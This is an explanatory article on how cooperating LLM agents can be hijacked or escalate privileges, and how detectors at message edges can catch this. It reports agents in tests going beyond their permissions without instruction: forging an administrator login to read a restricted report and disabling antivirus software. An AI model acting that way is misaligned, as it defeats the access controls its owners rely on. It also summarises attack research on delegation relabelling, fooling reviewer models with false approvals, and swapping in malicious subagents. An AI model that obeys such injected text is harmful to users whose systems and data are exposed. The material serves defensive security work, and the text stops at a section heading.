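# Detecting role hijacking and privilege escalation between cooperating LLM agents

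## Agents, messages, roles and privileges

Role hijacking and privilege escalation are security failures that can occur when several AI agents work on a job together. The agents send each other messages, which often state or imply that the sender is the job's coordinator, the user or an administrator. An agent that believes a false claim like this may delete files, disclose records or pay money without authorization. Roughly, role hijacking means that a sender takes on a role the system's owner never assigned to it, and privilege escalation means that someone causes an action they had no right to cause. Detection means noticing either one, preferably before the action is carried out.

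### Agents and delegation

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a mailbox or move money. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, use the word *agent* for the model together with its *harness*, meaning the code, configuration and execution logic around the model. They took apart the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, among them the coding assistants Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and they model an agent's work as a loop. The harness assembles an input, called the *context*, and sends it to the model. The model returns some text and perhaps a choice of tools, which are programs for jobs such as searching the web or running a command. The harness runs those tools, after whatever access checks or requests for approval its developers built in, and adds the results to the context for the next round. With $C_i$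 for the context at round $i$, $M$ for the model, $\mathcal{T}$ for the available tools and $\mathcal{E}$ for the environment they act on, the loop is

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T}), \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; \mathcal{E}).$$

The model acts only through the harness, and its only information about the current task is what the harness puts into the context. Li and colleagues found that this context included the user's request, the vendor's built-in instructions, memory files from earlier sessions, descriptions of third-party tools, directory listings and recent commit messages from a code repository.

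A *coordinator* (many papers write *orchestrator*) is an agent that splits up a job and delegates the parts to other agents, its *subagents*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra mode" that delegates tasks to subagents to speed up complex work. In a smaller example from *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guardrails for groups of agents, a coordinator has one agent query a database for department statistics and another email the summary, so the agent with the database tool never needs the email tool.

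The coordinator's model cannot send text directly to the subagent's model, so it writes out a task and the harness delivers it. In the harnesses that Li and colleagues describe, a subagent starts with a fresh context and receives its definition file, a short text describing its job, as its standing instructions. The harness then inserts the delegated task where a human's words would normally appear, as if it were a user's request. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this placement in coding agents.

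Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a public document that sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models, treats messages between a Claude model and its subagents differently depending on their direction. A Claude model that directs subagents counts as their operator or user, or both, and they should give its instructions the corresponding weight. What the subagents send back counts as a "conversational input", the same category as a search result or a shared document, so the directing model should treat it as information rather than as instructions.

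### The instruction hierarchy

Model providers divide the context into messages, each labelled with a *message role*. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, lists five roles (OpenAI, 2025): *system* for messages from OpenAI itself, *developer* for the company that builds an application on the model, *user* for the end user, *assistant* for the model's own output and *tool* for the output of programs. The application sets the label, not the model. The label does not reliably show where a message came from, because OpenAI describes the user role as a catch-all for data that an application wants to give the model, as well as the place for end users' input, and it lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote.

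Other providers divide the context differently. Anthropic's interface returns tool results in structured blocks inside user messages, while Google's Gemini interface has separate items for function results. None of the formats that He and colleagues compare has a message type for another agent, so a harness that passes a message between agents has to put it under a label meant for something else.

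The labels matter because of the *instruction hierarchy*, a rule that when instructions conflict, system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the rule to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, and uses the term *instruction privilege* for an instruction's level of authority over the model's behaviour. This level depends on how far the system's designer trusts the instruction's source. Existing work assigns it by message role, so the label serves as a proxy for the source.

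OpenAI's own hierarchy has more levels. Fixed "root" rules come first, then system, developer and user instructions, then defaults that context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. Anthropic ranks itself first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users, but does not treat the order as strict, because users keep some entitlements that operators cannot remove. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (thezvi) compared the versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

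Ranking messages by privilege is harder when a message isn't plainly an instruction or data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a message as content paired with a privilege level, then uses a small example to show that this pair doesn't determine which of the two a message is. A system prompt (the system message at the start of the context) forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The user makes a request, and a tool returns an email. The example has two versions, which can't be told apart from the email alone because its wording is identical in both. The email is only information in one version, but in the other the surrounding conversation turns it into an implied directive to share the details, which conflicts with the system prompt.

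Providers explicitly train models to prefer higher-ranked instructions. He and colleagues argue that ordinary training data push the same way, because replies in recorded conversations mostly follow what system and user messages ask. Models therefore tend to follow the hierarchy, but inconsistently. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put conflicting instructions in different places in an agent's context and recorded which one the model carried out. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy placed first in the system or developer message *less* often than the same text placed first as a labelled user message. This held in all 26 combinations of model and mode tested, by margins from 6.41 to 48.75%. These controlled conflicts do not measure how often real deployments go wrong, but they do show that putting an instruction in the system role does not guarantee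 that the model will follow it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI again acknowledged with the October 2026 revision of its model guidelines that current models do not fully reflect them.

### What an agent may be told and what it can do

Instruction privilege governs how much a text sways the model. *Tool permission* governs which actions the surrounding software will carry out when the model requests them. Either can exist without the other, though people confuse them because both seem to describe what the agent is allowed to do. A system message ordering a payment has the highest privilege, but it has no effect if the agent has no payment tool. If the agent has one, even a line in a web page with no privilege can lead to a payment, as long as the model follows it and the software doesn't block the request.

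The software can block an action in more than one way. The simplest ways are to leave the tool out or to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with, for example, network access switched off. Codex adds a more flexible check to its sandbox. When an action needs permissions beyond the sandbox, a separate reviewer model reads a transcript of the conversation and the proposed action, then answers "allow" or "block". It allows low-risk actions and actions that the user clearly asked for. Claude Code and Qwen Code have similar modes. The reviewer controls tool permissions, but it uses the message roles in the transcript to determine what the user asked for. A wrong role label can therefore mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

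The distinction matters in practice when agents delegate, because an agent without a tool can ask an agent that has it. According to thezvi, the October 2026 Model Spec includes a new note that OpenAI's models should not get around restrictions by delegating. That guidance is sensible, but it acts on the model through training, with the unevenness just described. A limit in the harness of the agent that holds the tool does not depend on the delegating model behaving well.

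### Three meanings of "role"

So far, "role" has meant the label on a message. In work on groups of agents, the word has two other common meanings, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

The *assigned role* is the job, with its limits, that the system's owner gave an agent, such as "reads invoices, may not pay them". An agent keeps the same assigned role from one message to the next. In many systems, the role is written only in a sentence or two of the agent's system prompt. Kachuee and colleagues have the owner write it separately in an Agent Charter, which records the agent's objective, the kinds of message it may accept and send, and the capabilities in and out of its scope. A separate configuration links each running agent to its charter, so ordinary code can look up what the agent is for without consulting a model.

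The *claimed role* is the role that a message's text gives its sender. Anyone who can write text can claim any role. For example, a message may claim to come from Anthropic. Anthropic tells its models to be suspicious of such claims when they are unverified, and to assume by default that they are not talking with the company.

The meanings of "role" can all differ for a single message. Suppose an agent whose owner assigned it to read mail writes a request and signs it as the administrator, and the harness delivers the text to a second agent as a user message. The assigned role is mail reader, the claimed role is administrator and the message role is user. None of these determines whether the sender has the authority to make the request. That depends on the *principal*, the person or program on whose authority an action is taken. A mail reader may well be passing on a request that its principal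 is fully entitled to make.

### The message edge

The *message edge* is the point between two agents where a message has left the sender but has not yet entered the receiver's context. It is a natural place to compare claimed roles with assigned ones. The text is complete, so it includes any claimed role, and both agents' assigned roles are available if the owner wrote them down. A check can also still hold the message back before it reaches the receiving model.

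Kachuee and colleagues give a precise account of what a check can observe at such a boundary. They represent an event as

$$e_t = (\tau_t, s_t, r_t, x_t, c_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the type of event (a message between agents, say, or a tool call), $s_t$ the sender, $r_t$ the receiver, $x_t$ the payload, meaning the content itself, and $c_t$ the observable context. The check also receives the events that came before, the agents' charters and the owner's policy. It returns a judgement on whether the event breaks the policy and a decision on what to do about it. The history is often what makes a message intelligible, since "go ahead with the second one" means nothing by itself.

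The same check works for agents whose internals the owner cannot inspect. Some agents run on software with hooks where a guardrail can inspect and stop each step. Others are third-party services that expose only requests and replies, so the message edge may be the only place to observe them. The check assumes that the software passing messages between agents is trustworthy and lets the check intercept them. The sender field may also be wrong if whatever filled it in is unreliable.

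A check has no access to the sending agent's reasoning or to anything the user wants but never stated. Some of OpenAI's models reason in a hidden chain of thought, which developers see in summary at most, and a third-party agent may reveal nothing at all. An agent that has been tricked can send the same messages as one doing its job properly. A check can use the request, the approvals and the written policy, but not the user's reasons for them or a change of mind that nobody recorded.

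### A payment system with three agents

For example, a company might handle its supplier invoices with three agents. The *Reader* reads suppliers' emails and reports what they contain, but may not make payments. The *Coordinator* delegates work to the other two. The *Payments agent* holds the tool that moves money. The user is the company's accounts manager, who records approvals in a register. Each approval is either for a single invoice or a standing approval for a known supplier's regular invoices up to a set amount. Suppliers can send invoices, but they are not principals and cannot authorise payments.

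In normal operation, an email enters the Reader's context as a tool result. The Reader sends a report with the invoice number, amount and bank account across a message edge to the Coordinator. The Coordinator finds a matching approval in the register and sends a task across a second edge to the Payments agent. The harness places the task in the Payments agent's context as a user message, and the agent pays. Every step is legitimate, but an account number that a supplier typed into an email is now labeled as part of a user request.

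Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar example from OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec. A model has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but it may still have to stop because of the bank details.

Things can go differently in the company's system in at least four ways:

- **Case A.** The Reader sends the Payments agent a request for payment, and the message claims to come from the Coordinator.
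- **Case B.** The real Coordinator passes a payment request to the Payments agent. The request began in a supplier's email, and the register holds no approval for it.
- **Case C.** The accounts manager approved the payment, but the bank account in the request is not the one that the manager approved.
- **Case D.** The request comes from the real Coordinator, a standing approval covers it, the amount is under the limit and the account is the usual one. It satisfies every written rule. But the invoice is for a service that the company stopped using months ago, and paying it serves no purpose of the user's.

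## Deciding what counts as role hijacking or privilege escalation

A detector for the company's payment system would read a log of messages and tool calls and mark the bad ones. To do that, it needs a definition based on facts that are in the log or could be added to it. Researchers have defined privilege escalation for agents in two ways, by comparing an action either with what the user's task needs or with what the people behind it have a right to do. The two definitions classify some ordinary events differently.

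### Actions that the task did not need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, build their definition on least privilege, the old security rule that a program should have only the rights its job requires. An agent in their model can call a tool with certain arguments or send a message to another agent, and both count as actions. For a user's query $q$, they write $T_q$ for the minimal set of actions needed to resolve it. The system passes through a series of states $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$ as it works. An escalation occurs if any agent, in any state, takes an action outside the minimal set:

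$$X_i \not\subseteq T_q \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of all actions that the agents, taken together, perform in state $S_i$.

An action includes its arguments. In Case C the Payments agent uses the right tool for the right invoice, but the payment falls outside $T_q$ because the account is wrong. Ji and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can interfere. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent made the planned tool calls in the planned order but gave access to the wrong person.

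Ji and colleagues also examine every kind of input and action in their model and identify five attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker can cause an escalation. Several use *prompt injection*, which is text written to make an LLM follow the writer's instructions instead of its user's.

- A malicious user puts the injected text in a query.
- The text arrives in a tool's result, such as a web page or an email.
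- The text sits in a database from which the agent retrieves documents.
- One agent sends instructions to another in a message.
- An unverified agent from a third party makes tool calls without authorization.

$T_q$ is hard for a monitor to use because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, it is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", an oracle being an imaginary source that always gives the right answer. To compute $T_q$ for "deal with this week's invoices", a monitor would have to know the minimal set of actions before the agents started, but that set depends on what the emails turn out to contain. Benchmark designers can act as the oracle by listing the expected actions for each test task. On a live system, a monitor can at best estimate $T_q$, and SEAgent, the enforcement system that Ji and colleagues built, works from written policies instead.

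Siu, He and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They judge an action by four properties: whether the user authorised the agent's objective, whether the action serves that objective, whether the instruction came from an authenticated source, and whether information stayed within permission boundaries. Checking these properties requires several oracle functions, including one that identifies which input contained the instruction the agent followed. They present these functions as a description of what a defence would need to know, and accept that perfect versions may not exist.

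Even with an oracle, the least-privilege definition counts some harmless actions as escalations. If the Coordinator asks the Reader to confirm an invoice number that it already has, the question is wasteful but harmless, yet it counts as an escalation because it isn't in the minimal set. A detector built this way would overwhelm its operators with alarms about inefficiency. Many jobs also have several equally short solutions, and the definition doesn't specify which of them is $T_q$.

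The definition can also catch too little, because it doesn't account for what the user is entitled to ask. If a house guest asks the agent to open the front door, the minimal set for that query contains only opening the door. Read literally, the definition doesn't count this as escalation even if the guest has no right to make the request, although Ji and colleagues list malicious users as a vector. The definition covers this case only if the oracle already accounts for who may ask for what.

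### Actions that the principal had no right to cause

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, put that knowledge into the definition. They start from the access-control system, the organisation's own record of who may do what. $P_t(u,a)$ is true if principal $u$ has permission for action $a$ at time $t$. $I(e,a)$ is the set of principals whose information influenced the action in execution $e$, either by supplying a value or by steering the choice of action. The action escalates privilege if at least one of them lacks permission for it:

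$$\exists u \in I(e,a) : \neg P_t(u,a)$$

An action that the task didn't require isn't flagged as long as everyone who influenced it may perform it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call such an action an "incidental goal action" if it contributes to the task's goal. Whether a message was an attack doesn't matter either, because the formula includes only influence and permission. Software can record both, at least in principle.

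The definition is strict, though. In one of their examples, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report, and the agent may do so only if Ava and Ben both have permission to make the update. Under the same rule, the company's ordinary invoice payments would count as escalation, because a supplier's email provides the amount and account number for every payment, and suppliers have no right to make payments. The company could give suppliers a payment permission and restrict it with separate checks on the amount and the account, but it would be strange to record suppliers as having that permission.

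The company could also ask a looser question, which is whether the principal whose authority the action rests on had the right to cause it, counting the amount and the account as part of the action. A normal payment passes because it rests on the accounts manager's approval. Case B fails because the request came from a supplier and nobody with the right to approve it did so. Case C fails because the manager approved a payment to a different account. The drawbacks are that somebody has to establish whose authority an action rests on, and that the check misses a supplier who steers a payment within the terms of an approval. The looser question is still the better one to log for a business that relies on data from outsiders.

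Both versions miss harm that someone does with rights they really have. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that an adversary may use authority it already holds without escalating anything. For example, an accounts manager who approves a friend's inflated invoice commits fraud without escalating privileges. Case D also passes, because the standing approval covers the payment. The mistake there is in the register, since someone should have removed the approval when the company stopped using the service.

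The least-privilege definition catches Case D only if the oracle judges the request by the user's intent. Ji and colleagues leave this open, because they describe $T_q$ both as what the user's query requires and as what the user's intent requires. An instruction to pay all approved invoices requires this payment, but the manager's intent does not.

The access-control definition leaves out misuse of rights already held, but this gap is worth accepting. Such misuse does real damage, but showing it takes evidence about people's purposes. Records can show whether escalation occurred, but a detector that also counts misuse as escalation can no longer rely on them alone.

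### The confused deputy

A program can cause an escalation even when every permission check gives the correct result. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

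Hardy finds no one clearly to blame. The code that wrote to the file the user named was correct when its programmers wrote it. A list of forbidden names would need changing whenever anyone added a sensitive file. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

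An agent that uses its own credentials to work for users is in the same position as the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a sequence much like Case B. A user authorises a coordinator to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a request for a side effect, such as a payment, and the coordinator forwards it to a finance agent without the restriction that the job is read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that an email caused the call.

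The agent version of Hardy's confused deputy is harder to catch than the original. The program making the decision is a model whose choices are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority is spread across people, operators, software and subagents. The bad request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's user in Hardy's example had to supply a file name openly.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a malicious agent. A user installs a browsing application from a third-party repository. The application includes a search agent with hidden instructions to ask the other agents to unlock the front door before it searches. The search agent has no tool for unlocking the door, but the smart-lock agent does and opens it. A benign search agent can trigger the same sequence of actions after reading an attacker's text. Ji and colleagues also reproduced the attacks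 on two other agent frameworks.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A log check that compares each action with the permissions of the agent that carried it out will miss every confused deputy, because the deputy does have the permission. The check has to use the rights of whoever originated the request instead.

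### Collusion

In *collusion*, two programs combine their permissions to do something that neither could do alone. Ji and colleagues take the idea from Android phones. One app can read the user's Gmail credentials but cannot reach the internet, so it passes them to a second app that can send them out. Neither app has to trick the other, because their makers built them to work together.

Privilege escalation between agents is hard to judge because cooperating agents are meant to combine their permissions. In the example from *MAS-Guard*, one agent queries a database for department statistics and another emails the summary, and neither can do both. The same two steps would be a leak if the data were payroll records and the recipient were an outsider. Only a rule about the combined effect can distinguish the two cases, such as a ban on sending anything from the payroll table outside the company.

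The strict access-control definition catches the Android case if each app counts as a principal, because the app that read the credentials influenced the sending but has no permission to send. By the same reasoning, it would also flag the harmless department summary. It does not cover cases where each principal is permitted to perform the action individually, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt set that kind of collusion aside as a separate policy question.

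### Hijacking without escalation, and the reverse

Escalation concerns what somebody causes, while role hijacking concerns the role under which a message or an agent operates. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "role hijacking" quite narrowly, for an attack in which one agent talks others out of their assigned jobs. The attacking agent may divert them to irrelevant activities, give them unsuitable roles or unauthorised tasks, or plant cues that contradict their limits. This definition leaves out Case A, where the Payments agent keeps its own job but may accept a false claim about the sender's job.

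Wang and colleagues tested the attack on groups of agents that answered questions together, linked in five patterns such as a chain or a star. In their main set-up, one of six working agents was malicious. Without a defence, role hijacking lowered accuracy by about 12 to 45 percentage points, depending on the pattern and the question set. The largest loss was on simple true-or-false facts in the star pattern, where accuracy fell from 98.18% to 53.38%. Accuracy measures hijacking only indirectly, because it doesn't show whether any agent left its role, and a persuasive wrong answer from the malicious agent would lower it too. Because the agents' task was to answer questions, any hijacking that did occur involved no unauthorised payment or disclosure.

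The payment system can produce the same combination. If the Payments agent accepts the Reader's claim in Case A, that is hijacking. Whether it is also escalation depends on the register. The manager may have approved paying that invoice to that account. In that case there is no escalation, because the company has paid a bill it meant to pay, though by an improper route.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks between agents in companies, includes a test of escalation without hijacking, in which there is no attacker and nobody lies about their role. A requester with low privileges sends an assistant a legitimate planning request that never asks for private data. The assistant can only search a public directory, so it has to delegate to a specialist agent that can read a person's full record. The test's rules deny everything they don't expressly allow, and they allow this requester to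 see only the public fields. If the assistant passes on a private field from the specialist's reply, the requester has received data it had no right to. The test covers HR, finance and security, with three harmless phrasings of the request for each.

The log therefore needs a separate entry for each question. A single "attack" field would not distinguish a false role from an unauthorised payment, and the company would need to respond to them differently.

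### Delegation, reassignment and overreach

Delegation deliberately transfers authority, so the definition must allow for legitimate transfers. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt count a delegation as secure when it is explicit, recorded, unexpired, unrevoked and no wider than the authority of the person who grants it. The accounts manager can let a colleague approve small invoices for a week by recording the permission in the register, and payments on the colleague's approval are then legitimate. A message telling the Payments agent that the colleague has this right is only a claim until it is confirmed in the register.

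The Coordinator has no payment tool, but it properly delegates payments every day because it passes on the manager's authority. It escalates its privileges if it creates a new agent, gives that agent the payment tool and has it pay an unapproved bill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this manoeuvre as a variant of the confused deputy, possible only where agents can launch other agents. The Coordinator doesn't claim a false role in this case, but it exceeds the authority of its real one.

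Roles and permissions can also change while a task is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that in long chains of delegation such changes must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start of the task is not enough. The access-control definition accounts for these changes by using $P_t$, the permissions in force when the action is taken. If the manager withdraws a standing approval at 10:00 while a request is waiting, a payment at 10:05 is an escalation, even though the request was valid when the Coordinator sent it.

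The same goes for assigned roles. If the owner makes the Reader acting Coordinator for the afternoon, its claim to be Coordinator is true during that time, and a detector using yesterday's role list would raise a false alarm. A related failure is the *orphaned instance*, a subagent that keeps running after someone has shut down its supervisor. Its later actions count as escalation if its authority ended with the supervisor, so the owner needs to decide beforehand whether it does.

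### Escalation with no attacker

Ji and colleagues limit their work by assuming that agents don't escalate privileges unless adversarial input prompts them to. In March 2026, Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* described tests in which this assumption failed. Irregular, a security company that evaluates the cyber capabilities of AI models, built a network for a fictional company and gave agents routine office jobs there.

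In the test most relevant to the assumption, a user asked who the company's next chief executive would be. The name appeared only in a restricted report on the internal wiki. A Lead agent gave the job to an Analyst subagent with an ordinary user's login. The wiki refused access, and the Analyst reported this. The Lead had standing instructions to refuse excuses and have subagents work around obstacles, so it kept pressing, in some runs by inventing emergencies and ordering the Analyst to exploit weaknesses. The Analyst then found a flaw in the wiki's software, forged an administrator's login and fetched the report. Nobody had injected any text, and the agents' instructions did not mention security.

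This is clearly escalation under the access-control definition, since nothing in the task gave the Analyst an administrator's rights. The least-privilege definition works surprisingly badly here because the answer existed only in the restricted report, so breaking in was arguably one of the actions the query required, unless the oracle rules out illegitimate means. As for hijacking, the Lead did hold the role it used, but it used that role far beyond any reasonable scope, although its owner had written the instructions that led it to do so.

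The other two tests started with a malicious person. In one, a requester asked a backup agent to download a file that was malware, and in one of the runs the agent found an administrator's password and used it to switch off the antivirus software. In the other, a user falsely claimed that management had approved a social media post containing a password. A Reviewer agent objected, and an Author agent sometimes persuaded it to change its mind, which comes close to Wang and colleagues' role hijacking. Irregular calls this collusion as well, though the agents relied on persuasion rather than combined permissions. Irregular wrote in its online summary that "no adversarial prompting was involved". That is fully true of the wiki test but only partly true of the other two, where the attacker asked for something harmful but never told the agents to get around the defences.

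Irregular published no success rates, and the agents refused in most runs of the password test. The tests show that agents given a fairly common kind of instruction can escalate privileges without being asked to, but not how often they do.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a risk report covering February to March 2026, adds evidence from outside Irregular's network. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from the compilers' own capability evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The compilers believe that most of the public cases happened in real use. They chose cases for interest and detail, so the total doesn't measure frequency. Their test is also broader than whether an agent had the right to act as it did. They found that no agent had effectively disabled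 monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

A detector that looks only for attackers would miss the wiki break-in. The access-control question applies even when there is no attacker, and its answer is the same whether a supplier, a manager or the agents themselves started the problem.

### Event types and the facts that decide them

A check at the message edge acts before the receiving agent has done anything, so some of the deciding facts don't exist yet.

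| Event | Fact that decides it | Visible at the message edge? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim to a role (Case A) | Whether the sender's assigned role matches the claimed one | Yes, if the sender field is reliable and the owner has written the roles down |
| Agent talked out of its assigned job | Whether the receiver then acts outside its assigned role | Only the attempt |
| Confused deputy (Case B) | Whether the principal behind the request had the right to cause the action | Only with a record of the request's origin or of the approval it needs |
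| Approved action with altered details (Case C) | Whether the approval covers this amount and account | Yes, if the message states them and the check can read the register |
| Collusion | Whether policy allows the combined effect | Seldom in one message; the check needs the history and a rule about combinations |
| Legitimate delegation | Whether a recorded grant, within the grantor's own rights, is in force | Yes, if the check can look up the grant |
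| Permission withdrawn during a task | Whether the permission is in force when the action goes out | Not conclusively, because it can change after the message has passed |
| True role used beyond its scope | Whether the request exceeds the limits of the sender's assigned role | Yes, if the owner has written the limits down |
| Escalation with no attacker | Whether the principal had the right to cause the action | In part: pressure between agents shows in messages, a break-in only in tool calls |
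| Misuse of held rights (Case D) | Whether the action serves the user's actual purpose | No |
| Superfluous but permitted action | Whether the principal had the right to cause it, which makes it neither hijacking nor escalation | The permission is visible, but often not the lack of need |

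## How a message gains authority its source does not have

In the company's payment system, a supplier's account number reaches the Payments agent in a user message even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can use the same path to pass off an instruction as the user's own. The same thing can happen through files that agents load in later sessions and through reports that agents accept from each other. A detector has to cover all three paths. On each path, a record that would expose the problem exists for a while and then disappears.

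### Relabelling during delegation

He and colleagues follow a piece of text through an agent system and compare the label it started with to the label it ends up with. They sort message roles into three levels. Tool is the lowest, user is above it, and "system-effective" covers system messages, developer messages and anything else a harness places above ordinary user requests. For a piece of content $c$, $P(c)$ is the level at which it first entered the system. $P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(k)}(c)$ is the level the harness gives it after carrying it into a new context $k$ times. Its instruction privilege has escalated if

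$$P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c).$$

Text in a downloaded file starts with tool-level authority because the agent reads the file with a tool. If the main agent copies that text into a task for a subagent, the harness inserts the task as a user message, which gives the text more authority than its source has.

The definition concerns only labels, so it applies even if nobody acts on the text. The payment system meets it every time it handles an invoice. An alarm that went off whenever text rose a level would flag all of the company's normal business, so a detector must also check whether someone entitled to approve the action did so.

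He and his colleagues ran two tests of whether the new label changes what a model does. The attacker controlled a code repository and had placed in it a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The server's source code made this plain. In the first test, Codex with GPT-5.5 read the request in a file, inspected the server's code, identified the danger and refused. In the second, the attacker also asked the agent to delegate the job. The main agent delegated it to a subagent running the same model, the harness presented the task as a user message, and the subagent started the server.

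He and colleagues attribute the reversal to the message type. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in context. The subagent's fresh context held a short order without the repository text that had surrounded the request in the main agent's context. Giving the subagent the same short order, labelled as text from a file, would separate the effect of the message type from that of the context.

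They then repeated the delegated version with automatic permission review switched on, so that a reviewer model had to approve the action. The reviewer rated the action high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". No user had approved it. The attacker had included in the delegated task an assurance that the risks were known, and the transcript labelled that assurance as the user's words. The reviewer judged the risk correctly and was wrong only about who had made the request. A more capable reviewer would have been given the same mislabelled transcript.

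A record of who wrote the task and a copy of the human's messages could have exposed the attack. The harness can identify the task's author with certainty because the text arrives in the main agent's call to the delegation tool, but it discards this information when it inserts the text as a user message. If the task had been labeled as the main agent's, the reviewer would have had to look for approval in the human's messages. Those messages are in the main agent's conversation, so the harness would also need to pass them to the reviewer.

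The other record, of which file the instruction came from, is lost earlier. The harness can log that the main agent read a file and later delegated a task, but the model writes the task as new text, so often only similar wording connects the two entries. A record of who wrote each message is easy to keep and would have been enough here. It would not be enough in Case B, because the Coordinator did write the payment request and is supposed to write such requests, so the check needs either the origin of the request or the register of approvals.

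### How often relabelling works

The larger experiment covered six coding harnesses and 13 attack objectives, such as stealing a password or key, deleting a database and giving the attacker a permanent login. In each test, the user asked the agent to set up a small to-do application from a repository that the attacker controlled. The researchers left the malicious code in readable Python so that a successful attack could not be due to the model being unable to understand the code. They also ensured that the harness did not initially load any of the attacker's content at a higher authority level.

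As baselines, they tried three known attacks that leave the text at the tool level. One presents the malicious step as a required security check, another imitates the model's own reasoning, and the third imitates the markings of a user's turn. Then they tried delegation. The table shows the best result from any single baseline attack beside the results for delegation.

| Harness | Automatic review | Objectives reached by best baseline attack | Delegation: success per attempt | Delegation: success once relabelled |
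|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex | Off | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Off | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code | Off | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi | Off | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode | Off | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |
| Claude Code | On | 0 of 13 | 37.1% | 86.7% |
| Codex | On | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen Code | On | 0 of 13 | 59.1% | 100% |

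Delegation reached all 13 objectives in every row, meaning it succeeded at least once in up to ten attempts at each objective. The headline figure of 97.3% is the mean of the last column, which excludes attempts where the main agent never passed the task on. The mean success rate per attempt is about 65%. The samples are small, with 13 to 41 attempts per row.

Claude Code has the lowest rates per attempt because its main agent delegated less readily. It treated direct orders in a project's introductory file as suspicious, so He and colleagues split the attack between two files. One listed the malicious script among ordinary set-up steps, and the other gave general advice to delegate any clear steps. With review off, the subagent carried out the attack every time the main agent delegated it. In one run, a subagent deleted the application's database, then warned the user and asked whether this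 was intended. Almost all of Claude Code's resistance came at the point where the main agent read the files.

An attacker can give text system-level authority by installing a custom subagent, because the text of the subagent's definition file becomes its system prompt. He et al. first used delegation to run an installation script, which replaced one of the harness's standard subagents with a malicious one of the same name. When the user later made an ordinary request, the main agent gave the job to the replacement without detecting the swap, and the replacement added malicious code to the user's program.

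The results depended on how openly the attacker described the goal. When the system prompt spelled out the malicious behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and set-up, and never in Claude Code. When the prompt only contained an instruction to call a separate script, the attack reached every objective, with a mean success rate of 80.3% per attempt. That rate seems to cover only the second stage. In Claude Code with review on, installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials and the later attack in 76.5%, and the second figure could not be higher than the first if it counted trials where installation failed. The 80.3% therefore can't be compared with the 97.3% to judge which route is more dangerous.

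In this version, turning on Codex's reviewer lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 72.2%. The reviewer can open files and inspect newly added function calls, so it examined what the code would do, which a wrong label doesn't hide.

Relabelling doesn't require a second agent. Some harnesses let an agent store a *persistent goal*, which the harness sends back to it as a user message until the work is finished. A *scheduled task* is similar, but the harness sends the stored text at a set time. He et al. tested four such paths in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 objectives through each one.

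Goals and schedules can also leave the reviewer with less evidence. Claude Code delivers the text of a scheduled task to the working agent but omits it from what the reviewer sees, and Codex removes a goal from the context before the reviewer considers later actions. The useful record is the tool call that created the goal or schedule, together with what the agent had read beforehand. The harness may send the stored text hours later, and the message does not refer to that call.

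### Files that load later

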